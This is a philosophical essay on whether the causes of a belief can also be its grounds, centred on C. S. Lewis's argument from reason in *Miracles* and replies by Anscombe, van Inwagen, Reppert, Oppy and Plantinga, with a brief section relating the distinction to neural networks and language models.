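# Causes and grounds: whether the mechanism behind a piece of reasoning can also explain why it is justified

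## Why someone believes something, and why the belief is justified

An explanation of a belief can state what caused the belief or what supports it. English uses the word "because" for both. *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, a chapter of C. S. Lewis's *Miracles* (1947) that he later rewrote, distinguishes the two uses with two sentences about a sick man. The first is "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday." The second is "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet." Lewis adds that the family knows Grandfather always gets up early.

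Lewis was a literary scholar who also wrote popular defences of Christianity, and the chapter is part of his argument that something exists besides nature. He added the passage on "because" in the 1960 edition. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, compared the two editions and found that Lewis kept the chapter's first six paragraphs and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. The grandfather example comes near the start of the new paragraphs.

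The lobster sentence links two events. Eating the lobster made the old man ill, whether or not anyone thought about it. The other sentence links two claims, using his late rising to support the conclusion that he is ill. If anything, the illness causes the late rising, so causation and support run in opposite directions. Lewis calls the first relation Cause and Effect and the second Ground and Consequent. He gives another pair in which the same two facts change places: "He cried out because it hurt him", and "It must have hurt him because he cried out". In mathematics the second relation appears without the first. If A equals C because both equal B, there is a ground and a consequent, but no event has taken place.

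Grounds for a belief can prove it or only make it likely. If two quantities each equal a third, they must equal each other. If someone who usually gets up early is still in bed late in the morning, he is likely to be ill, but he may have overslept.

Suppose that a granddaughter, Ruth, comes down to breakfast, sees the empty chair and concludes that her grandfather is ill. A *cause-effect explanation* of her belief is an account of what brought it about. She looked at the chair, she remembered his habits, and the thought came to her. A *mechanistic account* is a cause-effect explanation that traces each step through the parts of a system from input to output. For Ruth, it would start with light from the chair reaching her retina and follow the signals from cell to cell through her brain to whatever state her belief consists in. Nobody can yet write such an account for a human belief. A *ground-consequent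 explanation* is an account of what supports the belief, either by entailing it or by making it likely. Here, the support is that he has not got up and he always gets up early. This explanation does not mention Ruth, and it would apply equally well to a neighbour who knew the same two facts.

### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason", like "because", is used in several ways. Philosophers have distinguished these uses most thoroughly for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons for which someone acts, and reasons that explain an action without being of either kind. For example, a finance minister may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, which is that the tax will reduce obesity in children. If she is corrupt, she may instead introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.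 The effect on children still favours the tax, even though it is not her reason for introducing it.

Othello's murder of Desdemona introduces the third kind of reason. Iago has deceived Othello into believing that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so nothing favours killing her (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever favour murder). Othello acts on her supposed infidelity, but an onlooker who knows she is faithful would explain the murder by the fact that he believes she isn't. When Othello deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona rather than about his own beliefs.

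The same division holds for beliefs. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of work on the reasons for which people believe things, contrasts Bobby, who thinks he will meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, whose brain lesion has caused some groundless beliefs. The cookie is a very poor reason, but it is Bobby's reason. The lesion is a reason why Jessie has her beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. If a friend asked why she held them, she could cite the lesion once she had seen the scan, but she would be explaining her beliefs as a doctor might, without offering anything in their favour.

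So a reason can favour a belief, be the reason for which someone holds it, or merely explain why they hold it. The word "merely" is needed because a reason for which someone holds a belief normally helps to explain the belief too. One consideration can fill more than one role. The grandfather's failure to get up favours Ruth's belief that he is ill, and it is her reason for believing it.

### Having good grounds and using them

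Ruth's brother, Tom, also believes that their grandfather is ill, because he dreamed it in the night. At breakfast he notices the empty chair, and he knows as well as Ruth does how early their grandfather gets up, but he does not connect the two, and his belief still rests entirely on the dream. Ruth and Tom have the same good grounds for the same belief, but only Ruth holds it on those grounds.

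Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, use the term *basing* for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Ruth's belief is based on her reasons, while Tom has reasons that would support his belief but doesn't hold it for those reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most epistemologists think that a belief must be based on some reason to be justified, but that having a basis is not enough. Bobby's belief, for example, is based on a fortune cookie, which doesn't justify it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, describes Tom's situation by distinguishing justified belief from merely justifiable belief. Tom could justify his belief from what he already knows, but he is not justified in holding it until he makes the connection.

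Whether the belief is true is a separate question. If the grandfather is ill, Tom is right, just as someone can do the right thing for a bad reason. Bondy and Carter make this comparison with action in *Well-Founded Belief*, and they call a belief "well-founded" when a person properly holds it on the basis of good reasons, as Ruth does and Tom does not.

On the most common account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes it. Some philosophers have looked for a different account because of a much-discussed case from Keith Lehrer, in which a lawyer has good evidence for his belief but the evidence does not cause it.

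### The coincidence requirement

What supports Ruth's belief is also what produced it, so her case seems to involve more than having both a cause and a ground. Tom's belief has both too, but a dream produced it and an empty chair supports it. The *coincidence requirement* is the claim that a belief is reasoned only if what supports it is also what brings it about.

Lewis argues that an answer to the question "Why do you think this?" must give both a ground and a cause. It must give a ground because a conclusion that follows from nothing could be true only by a fluke, and a cause because an act of thinking is an event and events have causes. He writes that the two connections "must apply simultaneously to the same series of mental acts".

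The requirement applies only to reasoned beliefs and allows that there are others. Jessie's beliefs have causes but no grounds, so the requirement implies only that she did not reason her way to them. It also states only a necessary condition, since a ground could perhaps produce a belief by some strange route that no one would call reasoning.

Whether the same thing can both cause a belief and support it depends on what reasons are. Ruth's reason might be a state of her mind, her belief that the grandfather has not got up. It might be the fact that he has not got up, or the proposition that he has not got up, which could be false. *Epistemic Reasons II* calls these views mentalism, factualism and abstractionism, and all three have defenders. If reasons are states of mind, then one such state both causes Ruth's belief and supports it. A factualist can say that the grandfather's absence from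 the breakfast table does both, at least when Ruth has made no mistake. If he had slipped out to the garden at six, her thinking would have gone exactly the same way, but there would have been no fact of his staying in bed for her to reason from. An abstractionist has to separate the cause from the support, because a proposition is not an event and cannot cause anything. Ruth's mental state then causes her belief, and the *content* of that state supports it. The content of a thought, a sentence or an internal state is what it is about and what it represents as being so, and having content is what allows it to be true or false.

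On each of these readings, Ruth meets the requirement and Tom fails it, because no state, fact or proposition about the empty chair helps produce Tom's belief.

Whether a purely natural process can satisfy the requirement is the point at which philosophers divide. *Naturalism*, in Lewis's sense, is the view that earlier events within nature fully explain every event, thoughts included. Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher at Oxford, read a paper against the original version of his chapter at the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, never took part in that exchange, but his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted as the first chapter of Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), became the usual starting point for the view opposed to both of them. The three positions are these:

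- Lewis holds that the requirement is real and that natural causes alone cannot meet it, because on his argument a belief that such causes fully explain has no room left for grounds.
- Anscombe denies that grounds have to be causes.
- Davidson and many naturalists hold that the requirement is real and that a physical mechanism can meet it.

Davidson wrote mainly about what people do, not what they believe. He argued in 1963 that giving a person's reason for an action is a kind of causal explanation, which he called a "rationalization", without implying that the person was making excuses. The primary reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a driver's desire to reach Katmandu and her belief that the left-hand road goes there together cause her to turn left at a fork. In a later essay, "Mental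 Events" (1970), Davidson defended a version of the view that mental events are physical events, while denying that strict laws cover them when we describe them in psychological terms. Taken together, the two essays allow reasons to be causes within the physical world. Other philosophers have applied the claim that reasons are causes to belief.

Anscombe agreed with Lewis that naturalism is untenable, as Smilde points out, but she objected to how he argued against it. Her position and Davidson's both count against Lewis's argument, but they differ on whether he was right to require a belief's cause and its ground to coincide. Anscombe's view was the more common one for some time. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were sure when Davidson's essay came out that a person's reason for acting could never be a cause, and he was mainly responsible for making the causal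 view dominant again in the philosophy of action. Most of the leading theories of basing are also causal, but a philosopher can accept one and still wonder, with Lewis, whether natural causes are the right sort.

### Why the question arises for machines

Nobody can inspect a human brain and see how a particular belief came about, but we can come much closer to doing this with a computer. In *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on how theories of meaning apply to artificial intelligence, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that refuses a mortgage to a woman named Lucie because a program, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit is a neural network, a program built from many small units that each turn a list of numbers into another list and pass it on. It has ten layers of 128 units, and every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, which makes about 150,000 connections,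 each with a numerical weight.

The bank shows Lucie the roughly 100,000 numbers that encode her finances and social media activity. It lets her follow the whole calculation, layer by layer, to her score of 550. It also explains how the weights were set. The programmers ran the network repeatedly on millions of old cases, and after each run the program adjusted its weights to bring its scores closer to the ones human assessors had given.

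All of this is cause-effect explanation, and the part about the calculation is a complete mechanistic account, but Lucie still does not have the explanation she wanted. She points to a unit in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. She then asks whether the score as a whole was based on her low income, her late card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows several fans of French film on Twitter. Her income and payments might at least count in favour of a low score, but whom she follows on Twitter presumably would not. She wants to know which considerations the score rests on, if any, and the bank can only point again to the arithmetic.

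SmartCredit outputs only a number. Language models are neural networks that generate text, and engineers can likewise record every number in their computation. But a language model can also write several paragraphs before its answer, citing facts and drawing intermediate conclusions, joined with "because" and "therefore", that read like a person's grounds. This bears directly on Lewis's two senses of "because", since the text may state excellent grounds for the answer without having helped produce it. The model would then be in Tom's position at the breakfast table. An investigator can test for this in a model, though not in Tom, by changing the text or the internal numbers and seeing whether the answer changes.

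## Lewis's argument that a fully caused belief leaves no room for grounds

In the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947), titled "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" in the first edition, Lewis argues that nobody could have good reasons for believing naturalism if it were true. He says naturalists need not have a natural explanation for every event yet, since science is unfinished, but naturalism would be false if we could see in advance that some event could never have one. Lewis thinks acts of reasoning are such events.

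He also thinks naturalists cannot do without reasoning. He says we know about anything beyond our present sensations, such as the solar system or the Spanish Armada, only by inference. People also reach theories about the universe by inference, so nobody could have a good argument for a theory that implied inference could not arrive at the truth.

### The argument of 1947

Lewis's first version is short:

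1. No thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, the system of nature produces every thought, and that system is not rational. Irrational causes can therefore fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thoughts that led anyone to accept naturalism.
4. An argument for naturalism would then be a proof that there are no proofs, which is nonsense.

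Lewis printed the first step in italics and called it a rule, as Smilde points out. By a "valid" thought he meant roughly one that gives us the truth, and he later said that "veridical" would have been a better word. The rule is easy to accept for a belief like Jessie's, which came from a brain lesion. Lesions, wishes and prejudices are irrational causes in the ordinary sense, because the beliefs they produce are usually unreasonable. Most natural causes are not like that. In *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, the naturalist philosopher Graham Oppy gives the example of a tree in his back yard, which sometimes causes him to think that there is a tree there. The tree is not rational, but that is no reason to doubt the thought.

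In 1948 Anscombe distinguished irrational causes from merely non-rational ones. Lewis accepted the correction and replaced "irrational" with "non-rational" in the chapter. The reworded rule is far from obvious, so he added paragraphs in 1960 that argue for it.

Lewis begins with a remark by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true, and so no reason to suppose that his brain was composed of atoms. Lewis takes this to refute strict materialism, and he thinks naturalism faces the same difficulty in a less obvious form. However, Haldane does not explain why someone whose thoughts depend on atoms should lack reasons for those thoughts. Oppy replies that the atoms in a brain do not wholly determine mental processes anyway. He holds that mental processes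 occur in networks of neurons that have been shaped by evolution and society and remain causally connected to their surroundings. This may be a fair correction of Haldane, but it would not worry Lewis, because evolution, society and surroundings are also part of nature.

### The argument of 1960

The revised argument runs as follows:

1. Acts of thinking are events. If naturalism is true, earlier natural events fully explain each of them.
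2. A train of thought can reach the truth, except by luck, only if each thought in it follows from what came before.
3. So the causes of a reasoned thought must also be its grounds, as the coincidence requirement says.
4. To have a cause is not to have a ground. If causes fully account for a belief, it would have arisen whether it had grounds or not.
5. The two relations can coincide only if one thought causes another by being seen to be a ground for it.
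6. To see that one thing is a ground for another is to know something, and the truth known must by itself determine the act of knowing it.
7. If naturalism is true, other causes fully explain every thought, which leaves no room for such acts of knowing.
8. So if naturalism is true nobody reasons, and nobody has reasoned their way to naturalism.

Lewis changed the tone of his argument as well as its content. Smilde, using a distinction from Victor Reppert, a philosopher who defends the argument, says that Lewis stopped threatening naturalists with the prospect that reason might not work. Anyone who argues with him already believes it does. In 1960 Lewis takes it as agreed that people reach truths by inference, and asks which view of the universe can explain this.

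Thoughts can cause other thoughts by association, as when Lewis thinks of parsnips and then of his first school. In the fifth step, Lewis says that one thought can also cause another when the thinker sees that the first is a ground for the second. Being a ground is not enough, because someone who thinks "This is glass" does not draw every conclusion that follows, and often draws none. If "seeing" is one more thought, it would need a ground of its own, a difficulty that Lewis Carroll raised in a story about a tortoise.

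Lewis says that acts of thought differ from other events because they have content. We can describe an inference in the past tense, as an event in someone's mind, by saying that B followed A in her thoughts. We can also describe what she grasped, by saying that B follows from A. Here we use the present tense because if B follows from A at all, it always does. Lewis argues that if the second description were an illusion, we would know nothing beyond the sensations of the moment.

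Lewis explains the sixth step by comparing knowing with hearing. Someone with a bad cold may have a ringing in the ears. If the cold fully explains the ringing, the person is not hearing anything, since to hear is to respond to an outside noise. If the cold explains only part of the ringing, only the rest is hearing. Lewis says that an act of knowing likewise has conditions, such as attention and reasonable health, but the truth known must be what makes it the knowledge it is. If something else explained it completely, it would not be knowledge.

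The comparison supports less than Lewis needs. When Ruth hears a bell, the bell shakes the air, the air moves her eardrum, and signals travel along a nerve to her brain. Even if this is a complete causal explanation of her experience, she is still hearing the bell, because the bell is part of the explanation. Ringing in her ears from a cold is not hearing, because no bell helps cause it. Likewise, a naturalist can agree that what Ruth knows must help explain her knowing it, and point out that her grandfather's absence from the table helps explain her belief that he is not there.

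Lewis's argument is stronger when applied to the inference itself. A man's absence from a chair affects the light that reaches an observer's eyes. But the truth that A equals C if both equal B is not an event, and it does not affect light or air. If this truth has to determine someone's act of grasping it, it is hard to say how it could fit into a causal account.

### Would the belief have arisen anyway?

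According to Lewis, people in ordinary disputes take for granted that a fully caused belief would have arisen with or without grounds. For example, someone who says "You say that because you are a capitalist" means that the other person would have said it anyway, so nobody need bother with his arguments.

Remarks like this can be fair. A factory owner might believe that higher wages will ruin the town, and he might have believed it whatever the figures showed. In that case his belief does not depend on the figures, even if they happen to support him.

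Ruth's belief that her grandfather is ill is different, even if a neuroscientist could trace every step that led to it. If he had got up, he would have been sitting in his chair, different light would have reached her eyes, and she would not have concluded that he was ill. If he usually slept late, she would have remembered that, and the empty chair would not have worried her. In either case, removing the ground would have changed the causes. Lewis says that causes work inevitably. This implies that the same causes would have produced the same belief, but not that those causes would have been present without the grounds.

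So the causes of the factory owner's belief discredit it because they would have operated regardless of the evidence. It does not matter whether anyone can explain the belief completely. We know very little about how Tom's dream produced his belief, but enough to see that he did not reason his way to it.

This answer works less well for grounds that could not have been missing. A and C cannot both equal B and yet differ from each other, so we cannot ask what a mathematician would have thought if they did. We can ask what she would have concluded from different premises. If she had believed that A equals B and that C does not, she would presumably not have concluded that A equals C. Her conclusions change with her premises as logic requires, but Lewis could still ask what makes them do so.

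### Van Inwagen's objection

Peter van Inwagen is an American philosopher who, like Lewis, is a Christian and rejects naturalism, but he does not think that this argument succeeds. Van Inwagen (2019), in *Argument C. S. Lewisa przeciwko naturalizmowi*, the Polish translation of an essay that came out in English in 2011, considers three answers to the question "Why do you think the Earth is round?":

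- The edge of the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always an arc of a circle, and only a sphere casts a round shadow from every angle.
- My parents and teachers drummed it into me when I was a child.
- Given the state of the universe in the remote past and the laws of physics, it was inevitable that I would now believe it.

Van Inwagen is willing to suppose that if a person believes the Earth is round only because he was drilled at school, then the Earth's shadow is not why he believes it. But his other beliefs might still be rational, since naturalism does not imply that all beliefs come from drilling. If the laws of physics are deterministic, which van Inwagen grants for the sake of argument although many naturalists deny it, naturalism implies only that every belief has a causal explanation that goes back to the remote past. Lewis therefore has to show that this kind of explanation also rules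 out the shadow as a reason for the belief, and van Inwagen can find no argument for this beyond the fact that the explanation is causal.

To show how the explanations might fit together, van Inwagen describes a woman called Phoebe, who believes that Lewis fought in the First World War. She believes that Lewis says so in his autobiography, *Surprised by Joy*, and that nobody puts easily detected falsehoods in an autobiography. If she is a physical thing and physical things can have beliefs, as Lewis allows for the sake of argument, there seems to be no reason why these two beliefs could not cause the third. They are also her grounds for it. The remote past could then have caused her belief by first causing the other two. Van Inwagen compares this to a murder in which a husband's jealousy causes his wife's death by way of arsenic in the sugar, the tea she drinks and the failure of her organs.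 The arsenic is still a cause of her death, even though the jealousy is one too.

Phoebe's two beliefs might also have caused the third in a way unrelated to their supporting it. Van Inwagen does not claim that inference is just one belief causing another, or that he has proved naturalism compatible with reasoning. He compares himself to a defence lawyer, who only has to show that the prosecution has not made its case. To the objection that we should then suspend judgement, he replies that people quite properly hold views about free will and the existence of a world outside our minds, though nobody has proved that we have free will or that such a world exists.

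### Replies on Lewis's behalf

Reppert answered that van Inwagen had overlooked Lewis's point that nature, as naturalists conceive it, is not rational. He appealed to William Hasker's argument that a materialist has to say that the basic workings of the physical world are mechanical and purposeless, that nothing outside the physical world affects it, and that everything else depends on those workings. If all the basic causes are non-rational, Reppert said, van Inwagen is not entitled to bring in reasons as the most recent causes. He likened doing so to invoking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "skyhook", a mental power that does not arise from anything mindless.

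Van Inwagen's example does not obviously require a skyhook, since Phoebe's beliefs trace back to mindless events. Reppert must mean that this history leaves the beliefs no role as reasons. His own version of Lewis's argument begins with the premises that nobody rationally infers a belief if non-rational causes can fully explain it, and that such causes can fully explain every belief if naturalism is true.

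Oppy accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He thinks that beliefs are brain states and that inferring is a kind of brain activity. If a rational inference fully explains Phoebe's belief, then so does some brain activity, because the inference is that activity. Calling the activity a non-rational cause would therefore mean calling a rational inference non-rational. Reppert can reply that Oppy needed to show that brain activity can be a rational inference and has only assumed it. But Reppert has also assumed that a cause is non-rational if a scientist can describe it without mentioning reasons. Lewis's argument does not settle which of them is right.

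*Is Deterministic Naturalism Compatible with Rational Belief Based on Reasoning?* (2024), an article in the Polish journal *Roczniki Filozoficzne*, defends Lewis differently. It argues that van Inwagen attributes to Lewis a premise that Lewis does not use. On its reading, Lewis allows that a causal explanation and a rational one can both be correct, but claims that naturalism leaves no room for the insights that reasoning involves. The article adds that the example of Phoebe is not enough to show that the two explanations are compatible.

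The 1960 chapter supports much of this reading. Lewis says that both relations must hold between the same thoughts, and he is willing to call "being known" a kind of causation, provided we admit that it is a unique kind. He could hardly say this if he thought that a belief with any cause at all could not have grounds. But the complaint about Phoebe is weaker, because van Inwagen says explicitly that he is not trying to prove compatibility. If the article is right about what Lewis meant, his argument depends on the claim that the truth known must by itself determine the act of knowing, and his only support for this claim is the comparison with hearing.

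### Grounds and brain states

Lewis asks how having or lacking grounds could affect whether someone holds a belief, if the belief is one link in a chain of causes. David Kyle Johnson, a critic of the argument, answers that grounds *supervene* on events in the brain, meaning that the grounds cannot differ unless the brain events differ too. If Johnson is right, Ruth could have failed to grasp that her grandfather was still in bed, or that this was a sign of illness, only if her brain had been in a different state, and that state might well have produced a different belief.

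John Beversluis, who wrote a book on Lewis's case for Christianity, made the related suggestion that Lewis could have avoided the problem by accepting that brain processes are causally necessary for acts of rational inference, while denying that such acts are nothing more than those processes. This is not enough by itself, because Lewis already grants that knowing has necessary conditions. He objects only to the claim that natural causes explain it completely, and causes can be necessary without being sufficient.

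Johnson's reply goes further and answers Lewis's question about what would have happened if the grounds had been missing, but it leaves two other things unexplained.

A shadow supervenes on the light and the object that casts it, which means that it cannot change unless one of them changes, but it does not push anything. The grounds that Ruth grasps could depend on her brain in the same way and have no influence on what she thinks next. This worry is behind the exclusion argument, which holds that if a physical cause is sufficient, reasons and meanings contribute nothing. DePoe, an American philosopher who prefers Lewis's argument to more recent ones, raises it against anyone who says that a belief can result both from a causal relation between brain states and from a logical relation between their contents. He thinks that on a naturalist view only the physical properties could cause the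 belief.

The other gap is that supervenience holds for bad reasoning as much as for good. Tom's thinking when he trusts his dream also supervenes on his brain, as does the thinking of someone who commits a fallacy. Johnson's principle therefore cannot explain what makes Ruth's belief reasoned and Tom's not. Lovell (2003), in *Philosophical Themes from C.S. Lewis*, suggests that one way to state Lewis's challenge is to ask whether naturalism can explain why causes and grounds coincide so widely and reliably. To meet it, a naturalist would have to say something about how brains come to move from one state to another in a way that fits what the states are about.

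DePoe has a further objection to saying that both relations hold. He says that countless conclusions follow from any set of premises but a given cause has only one effect, so the two relations cannot match. This objection is weaker than his worry about exclusion, because a naturalist need not hold that a premise causes a conclusion on its own. Ruth might have inferred from the empty chair that there would be more toast for everyone else. Her fondness for her grandfather and her knowledge of his age were also among the causes that led her to think of illness instead.

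### Whether natural selection could produce insight

Lewis expects naturalists to explain reasoning by evolution, and he denies that this could work. Natural selection, he says, eliminates harmful responses to the environment and multiplies useful ones. The human eye is a far more useful response to light than a patch of light-sensitive cells, but people learned what light is from experiments and the inferences they drew, not from having better eyes. Lewis concludes that responses could improve forever without becoming knowledge. He imagines creatures that feel delight only in what is useful to them and aversion only to what is dangerous, in exactly the right degrees. Such creatures might survive as well as we do without reasoning.

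Lewis says much the same about learning from experience. A man who has often found fire where he saw smoke will come to expect fire when he sees smoke. In the same way, people came to expect that every swan would be white and that water would always boil at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, until someone saw a black swan and someone else boiled water on a mountain, where it boils at a lower temperature. Lewis does not count such an expectation as an inference. He thinks reasoning starts when someone supposes that things which have always gone together are probably connected, and tries to find out how.

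Johnson objects that Lewis misunderstands evolution. He takes Lewis to imagine that a lucky mutation gave someone a brain process that happened to yield a true belief. Johnson says that brains instead grew more complex in small steps, and that abilities developed together. People became good at throwing spears because their muscle control and depth perception improved, not by a fluke. The mutation that gives a gazelle longer legs may arise by chance, but it is no accident that longer legs make it run faster. Similarly, it is no accident that a brain of a certain sort forms true beliefs.

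Lewis did not make quite this mistake. He allows for unlimited gradual improvement but says that it would still produce only better responses. When he speaks of a conclusion that could be true only by a fluke, he means one that does not follow from anything, and he is not talking about mutations. Still, his claim needs more support than he gives it. A sharper eye is not knowledge of light, but this does not rule out natural selection producing a brain that can do experiments. He distinguishes expecting fire when we see smoke from looking for the connection between them, but his only reason for thinking that evolution could not have led from the first to the second is that he finds it inconceivable.

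Naturalists sometimes argue that our habits of inference must reach the truth because they are useful. Lewis replies that this argument is itself an inference, and the reliability of inference is what is in question. Johnson answers that anyone could defend a bad argument this way, by claiming that some theory makes inference untrustworthy and then dismissing every defence of the theory because it uses inference. Johnson also points out that Lewis has just agreed with the naturalist that people do reach truths by inferring. This agreement weakens Lewis's reply considerably, because if both sides accept that inference works, a naturalist who looks for its origins is not trying to prove that it works, and can use inference in the search without circularity.

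### Plantinga's argument about reliability

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher, published a more cautious argument in 1993 and named Lewis's as an ancestor of it. It concerns three claims. R is the claim that our faculties for forming beliefs are reliable, N is naturalism, and E is the claim that our faculties came about in the way that evolutionary theory describes. DePoe sets out the steps:

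1. The probability of R, given N and E, is low. In symbols, P(R|N&E) is low.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E, and sees this, has a defeater for R, that is, a reason to give up believing it.
3. Anyone with a defeater for R has a defeater for every other belief they hold, including N and E.
4. So nobody can rationally accept N and E together.

Much of the dispute is about the probability of R. Plantinga starts from the fact that natural selection acts on what animals do, so beliefs matter to it only if they affect behaviour. He distinguishes four possibilities: beliefs might not cause behaviour at all; they might cause it, but not because of what they are about; they might cause it because of what they are about and do harm; or they might cause it because of what they are about and be useful. He thinks that even useful beliefs could be false. His example is a prehistoric man called Paul, who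 sees a tiger and runs. Paul might want to be eaten by a tiger but always run off to look for one more likely to eat him. Or he might take the tiger for a friendly cat and believe that the way to stroke it is to run away. Either way he survives. Plantinga argues that in each case the probability of R is low or impossible to estimate.

He also calculates how likely a process is to be reliable if each belief it produces has about an even chance of being true. Suppose that a modest standard of reliability requires three quarters of the beliefs to be true. Out of 1,000 independent beliefs, we would expect about 500 to be true, give or take roughly 16, and the probability of 750 or more is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

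The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the beliefs being independent. If someone's faculties were equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong, each of her beliefs, taken alone, would still be as likely to be true as false, but the probability that at least 750 out of 1,000 were true would be one half. Ruth's beliefs about the chair, the table and the stairs all depend on her eyesight, so if her eyes work, most of these beliefs will be true. Plantinga's tiny figure follows only if we already assume that a person's beliefs are connected neither to one another nor to the world.

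In 1998 the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober objected that Plantinga's argument assigned probabilities without evidence. Plantinga described a man whose false beliefs happen to save him from tigers, but they said he also needed to show that brains which produced such beliefs were available for natural selection to act on, and that they would have done as well as brains which produced true ones. They also questioned the step from a low probability to a defeater for all our beliefs. Even if N and E gave us reason to doubt that nine tenths of our beliefs are true, we might still be right to think that a fair number are. They added that theists are no better able than naturalists to refute a thoroughgoing sceptic without assuming what they set out to prove.

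Oppy discusses a version in which R covers only beliefs about metaphysics, the most general questions about what exists. He agrees that our faculties are unreliable there, since metaphysicians disagree about nearly everything. But theism is as much a metaphysical belief as naturalism is, so any problem this raises applies to both. He does not think it is a problem, because a person can consistently regard each of many beliefs as somewhat more likely than not while doubting that the great majority of them are true.

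Oppy thinks that natural selection favours accuracy in everyday beliefs. He rejects the suggestion that animals might do just as well if they saw large things as small, arguing that they would misjudge what to fight, flee from and eat, and that rivals who saw correctly would outlast them. A frog catches flies because states of its nervous system represent well enough where the flies are.

Plantinga answers that accuracy could help an animal only if the content of its beliefs affected what it did, and he thinks that on a materialist view content could not do this. He and Oppy therefore disagree mainly about whether the content of a physical state can be a cause, as Reppert and Oppy do over Lewis's argument.

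Lewis was not asking whether our beliefs are reliable, and DePoe thinks this makes his argument better than Plantinga's. DePoe borrows a case from Keith Lehrer, in which a surgeon puts a device in the head of a man called Truetemp without his knowledge. The device makes Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature perfectly reliable, but he has no idea why he has them and has not reasoned his way to any of them. DePoe also imagines a victim of a computer simulation who seems to see five trees and infers that there is an odd number of trees in front of him. There are no trees, and nearly everything he believes about his surroundings is false, but there is nothing wrong with the inference. A naturalist who convinced Plantinga that evolution had made us reliable would still have to show Lewis that we, unlike Truetemp, reason our way to some of our beliefs.

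## Anscombe's printed book: causes and grounds as answers to different questions

In 1985 Elizabeth Anscombe gave a talk to the Oxford C. S. Lewis Society about the chapter that Lewis had rewritten after her criticism. The talk came out as *C. S. Lewis's Rewrite of Chapter III of Miracles* (2015). The blog post *The argument from reason* (2017) quotes at length a passage in which she discusses Haldane's remark that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his mental processes, he has no reason to suppose that his beliefs are true.

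Anscombe thinks the remark seems convincing only because mental processes are mysterious, so she considers a more familiar case, a printed book. The printing machinery wholly determines the printed marks on the book's pages. Yet nobody would say that we therefore have no reason to think that what the book says is true. The marks' mechanical origin is irrelevant either way.

Haldane infers a lack of reasons from complete physical determination. This inference needs the general principle that if a physical process wholly determines a set of statements, nobody has any reason to believe them. The printed book is a counterexample. Suppose it is a geometry textbook with a sound proof on page 40 and a fallacious one on page 41. An engineer could explain how every letter on both pages got there by describing the plates, the ink and the rollers. She would give the same kind of explanation for both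 pages, and could do so without knowing which proof was sound. Someone would have to read the proofs to find that out.

### The reply of 1948

Anscombe had already made a similar point in the paper she read to the Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, which she reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*. She said that we can discuss whether a written argument is good reasoning without asking how anyone came to write it. Her paper was about the first version of Lewis's argument, which held that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it.

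Lewis supported the rule with two examples. We ignore a man with delirium tremens who says the house is full of rats and snakes, and a man's gloomy opinions impress us less if we know his liver is bad. Anscombe replies that we do this only because we already know delirium tremens causes hallucinations and a bad liver makes people gloomier than they have reason to be. People must have learned this by checking such men's beliefs against the facts. The examples therefore give us grounds for distrusting these two causes, but not causes in general.

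Anscombe also objects to Lewis's use of "irrational causes" for every cause that is not rational. The phrase normally suggests passion, self-interest or obstinate loyalty to a party. Tumours, jaundice and arthritis are a different kind of cause. If we blame them for irrational beliefs, we do so because we have found that people with these conditions regularly have such beliefs.

Victor Reppert accepts this correction in *The Argument from Reason and Lewis's Post-Anscombe Revision* (2006), but he does not think it helps the naturalist much. Naturalists who believe in natural selection also believe that Darwin inferred it from evidence, so they need his belief to have come from an inference. A cause can be free of prejudice and disease without being an inference. This is a fair reply, but it means Lewis can no longer argue that natural causes discredit a belief. He has to argue instead that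 no series of natural causes could be a case of inferring.

In another of Lewis's examples, a man thinks a dog is dangerous. He might think so because he has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house, or because the dog is black and he has been afraid of black dogs since one bit him in childhood. Lewis said that the first explanation supports the belief because it gives rational causes, while the second discredits it because it gives irrational ones.

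Anscombe finds the story of the bite unclear. If we ask the man how he knows the dog is dangerous, he may answer that it is black and that a black dog once bit him. He has then offered a ground, which we reject because we know enough about dogs to see that it is a bad one. Or he may shake his head, tremble and repeat that the dog is dangerous. His belief already seems groundless because he can offer nothing in its favour, and when somebody tells us about the bite, we are satisfied that it is groundless. We do not dismiss the belief in either case merely because it has a cause.

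But a man who can only tremble might still have noticed something about how the dog stood that he can't put into words. Once we learn that his fear comes from the bite, we stop looking for grounds of that kind. So even in Anscombe's own example, the causes of a belief help to settle whether the believer had grounds for it.

### The validity of reasoning

Lewis had also said that we must believe in the validity of reason and reject any theory that conflicts with this belief. Anscombe asks what the belief could amount to. We can ask whether a particular argument is valid, and sometimes whether a kind of argument is. But asking whether reasoning itself is valid seems to mean asking about "the validity of valid reasoning".

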